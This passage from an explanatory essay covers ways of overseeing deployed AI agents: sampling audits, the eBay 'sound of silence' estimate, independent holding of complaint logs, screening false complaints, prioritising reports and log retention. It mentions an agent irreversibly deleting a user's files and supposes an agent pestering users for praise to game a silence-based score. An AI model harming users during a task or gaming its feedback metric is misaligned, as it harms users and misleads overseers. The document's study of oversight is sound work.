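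Audits can also miss rare harms. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 sessions, an audit of 2,000 sessions will find no example about 98% of the time. Auditors can examine a larger share of the sessions in which an agent deleted files or spent money, then weight the results so that these sessions don't count too heavily in the overall estimate. Audits on this scale would be expensive and would require reading the sessions of people who never complained.

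### Silence on eBay

Research on eBay ratings offers a way to estimate dissatisfaction without inspecting individual transactions. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) studied 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002. Buyers commented on 68% of them, and 99% of their comments were positive. The comments alone would suggest that nearly every buyer was happy.

Dellarocas and Wood instead treated silence as a third kind of response. Their method works because eBay then let buyers and sellers rate each other. In the simplest case, each side is either satisfied or dissatisfied, and leaves a positive comment, a negative comment or none. That gives nine possible combinations of responses, whose frequencies supply eight independent facts. If nobody lies, there are only seven unknowns:

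- three for how often each combination of satisfied and dissatisfied traders occurs;
- four for how often satisfied and dissatisfied buyers and sellers leave a comment.

The researchers could therefore solve for the hidden rate of dissatisfaction. Their most detailed model, which also used the order of the comments and allowed for mild dissatisfaction, estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. Since buyers left only 354 neutral or negative comments, these estimates imply that about 3% of dissatisfied buyers said so publicly.

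This was partly because traders responded to each other's ratings. A negative comment made the other trader more likely to leave one in return, and a positive comment made a mildly dissatisfied trader less likely to complain. An agent's friendly closing message might also make mildly dissatisfied users less likely to complain.

The estimates depend on the model, and nobody asked the silent buyers whether they were satisfied. The method also needs two people who can each report on the same event. When an agent sells something, a marketplace could ask both the owner and the buyer how the sale went. The method wouldn't work for the deleted scans, because there was no second person to ask.

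Dellarocas and Wood also propose a simpler measure, publishing the number of transactions that received no feedback, which any platform could do. Fifty complaints mean something different if 900,000 other users gave a thumbs-up than if they said nothing. But a measure based on silence can be gamed as well. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) discusses later work on a revised score and warns that sellers who knew about it might pressure buyers more. An agent that lost points for silence would likewise have a reason to pester users for praise.

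### Who should hold the records?

A developer that holds all the complaints about its own agent can change what counts as a complaint, or train the agent on them, without telling anyone. This is harder to hide when an outside body holds the complaints, as NASA does with safety reports in US aviation.

An organisation that decides for itself what to pass on may fail to report even the incidents it is required to disclose. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 harmful events their systems had captured, but the hospitals had reported only five. The sample is small, but the hospitals already knew about these events.

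An outside body needs money and expertise, and it still depends on the developer for the log. As a compromise, users' complaints could go to the developer and the outside body at the same time, and the outside body could also keep fingerprints of the developer's logs. It could then detect an altered log, because the fingerprints wouldn't match, without having to store users' private files. This still wouldn't reveal anything the developer had failed to log.

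Storing complaints in one place creates a risk, because a list of unfixed faults would be valuable to attackers. Partly for this reason, Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to keep no central store of reports. As a result, FLARE-AI can't by itself follow complaints about one agent over time.

### Checking for false complaints

Logs also help against floods of false complaints, because a real deletion should leave a matching entry. The developer from the previous section receives 40 genuine complaints and 960 false ones in a day and can investigate 50. If 36 of the genuine complaints and only 10 of the false ones match the log, staff can investigate all 46, plus four chosen at random from those that don't match.

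Platforms shouldn't automatically reject complaints that don't match a logged session. Some logs will be incomplete, and people who were affected by an agent but never used it won't have a session of their own. Someone who received a message from an agent could instead submit that message, and the platform could look for the session that produced it. Matching also won't identify a user who deliberately gets an agent to delete files and then truthfully complains that it did.

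Stricter identity checks would stop some false complaints but also deter some honest people from complaining. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. A developer could let the platform confirm that a reporter has an account without showing investigators whose account it is.

Several honest people may also report the same event. If the woman and her brother both complain, the record should link their reports and count one deletion, but keep both accounts. It could also note whether either had read about similar deletions. A developer has no reason to discard reports prompted by publicity, which ICH still classes as spontaneous.

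### Which complaints should staff read first?

Even genuine complaints may outnumber the people available to investigate them. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor who had the resources to handle about half of the incoming work. Each month brought an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. The researchers ran each of four policies 100 times, over 15 simulated months. The score for setting priorities was:

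priority = log(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

Accessibility is how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem, on a scale from 0 to 1. The units of damage are arbitrary.

| Policy | Average potential damage of handled reports |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 |
| Random choice | 205 |
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| High priority, with a variety of risks | 458 |

Putting urgent reports first directed attention to more serious problems, as expected. It also shifted attention from users to experts. But the researchers had assumed that experts' reports would generally involve more damage, so the simulation doesn't show that users' complaints are less important.

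They then added a feedback loop, in which people report less when supervisors handle too few of their reports:

next month's incentive = this month's incentive × (1 + speed of adjustment × (share handled − share expected))

If users expect supervisors to handle half of their reports, supervisors handle only a fifth, and the speed of adjustment is 0.5, the incentive to report falls by 15% a month until it reaches a floor. In the simulation, users' incentives fell while experts' rose, and problems that mostly users reported came back. The effect of unmet expectations on reporting is an assumption, but it is consistent with NASA's experience that people stop reporting when they see no value in it. A developer could mistake the resulting drop in reports for an improvement in the agent.

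Cebrian and colleagues also tried the policies on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. They estimated damage from how toxic the language was, which would be a poor guide to how serious a complaint about an agent is. The woman wrote politely about an irreversible loss, while someone else might swear about a slow reply. A developer could instead rank complaints by the actions recorded in the log, such as a deletion, a payment or a message to a stranger.

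It would also be sensible to choose some complaints at random, so that the supervisor regularly sees the kinds of complaint its ranking puts last and can find out whether the ranking is wrong. The drawback is that the handled reports would be less serious on average. In the simulation, choosing one in five of them at random and the rest by urgency would have lowered their average potential damage from 559 to roughly 488.

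### How much of the log should anyone keep?

Most of these safeguards work better with fuller logs, but fuller logs expose more private information. The log of the clean-up might contain the names of the woman's medical files, her passwords and the text of her brother's letters. She can agree to share her own information with an investigator, but nobody has asked her brother, who never used the agent, whether his letters can be shared.

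Ezell and colleagues suggest separating what goes into a report from what the developer keeps. A report would contain a redacted log, the agent's version and a description of its tools. The developer would store the full log for a limited time and show it to investigators if the case justified it. For the deleted scans, the report could give the number and types of files without their names.

The time limit matters because people complain late. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both it and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. The woman noticed after nine days, so her log would have survived. But British patients took a median of 104 days to report a drug reaction, and a 30-day log would be gone by then. The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months,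 though Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to record tool calls or changes to an agent's memory.

A platform could preserve a log as soon as someone complains about the session, and keep logs longer when an agent handles money or other people's accounts, as Ezell and colleagues propose for risky uses. This would be more proportionate than keeping everything for years, which would solve the problem of late complaints but expose the data of millions of people who never complain. The platform could also keep a short record of irreversible actions, such as an agent deleting 312 files on a certain date, after it erases the rest of the log.

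Publishing less detail gives only partial protection. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend standard categories instead of free text in reports, so the woman's own words should stay in the restricted record. They also describe how someone could exploit published totals. Suppose a regulator publishes the number of complaints in a category only when there are at least 10. A competitor could send nine false complaints about a rival's agent. If a total then appeared, the competitor would know that somebody else had sent a real one.
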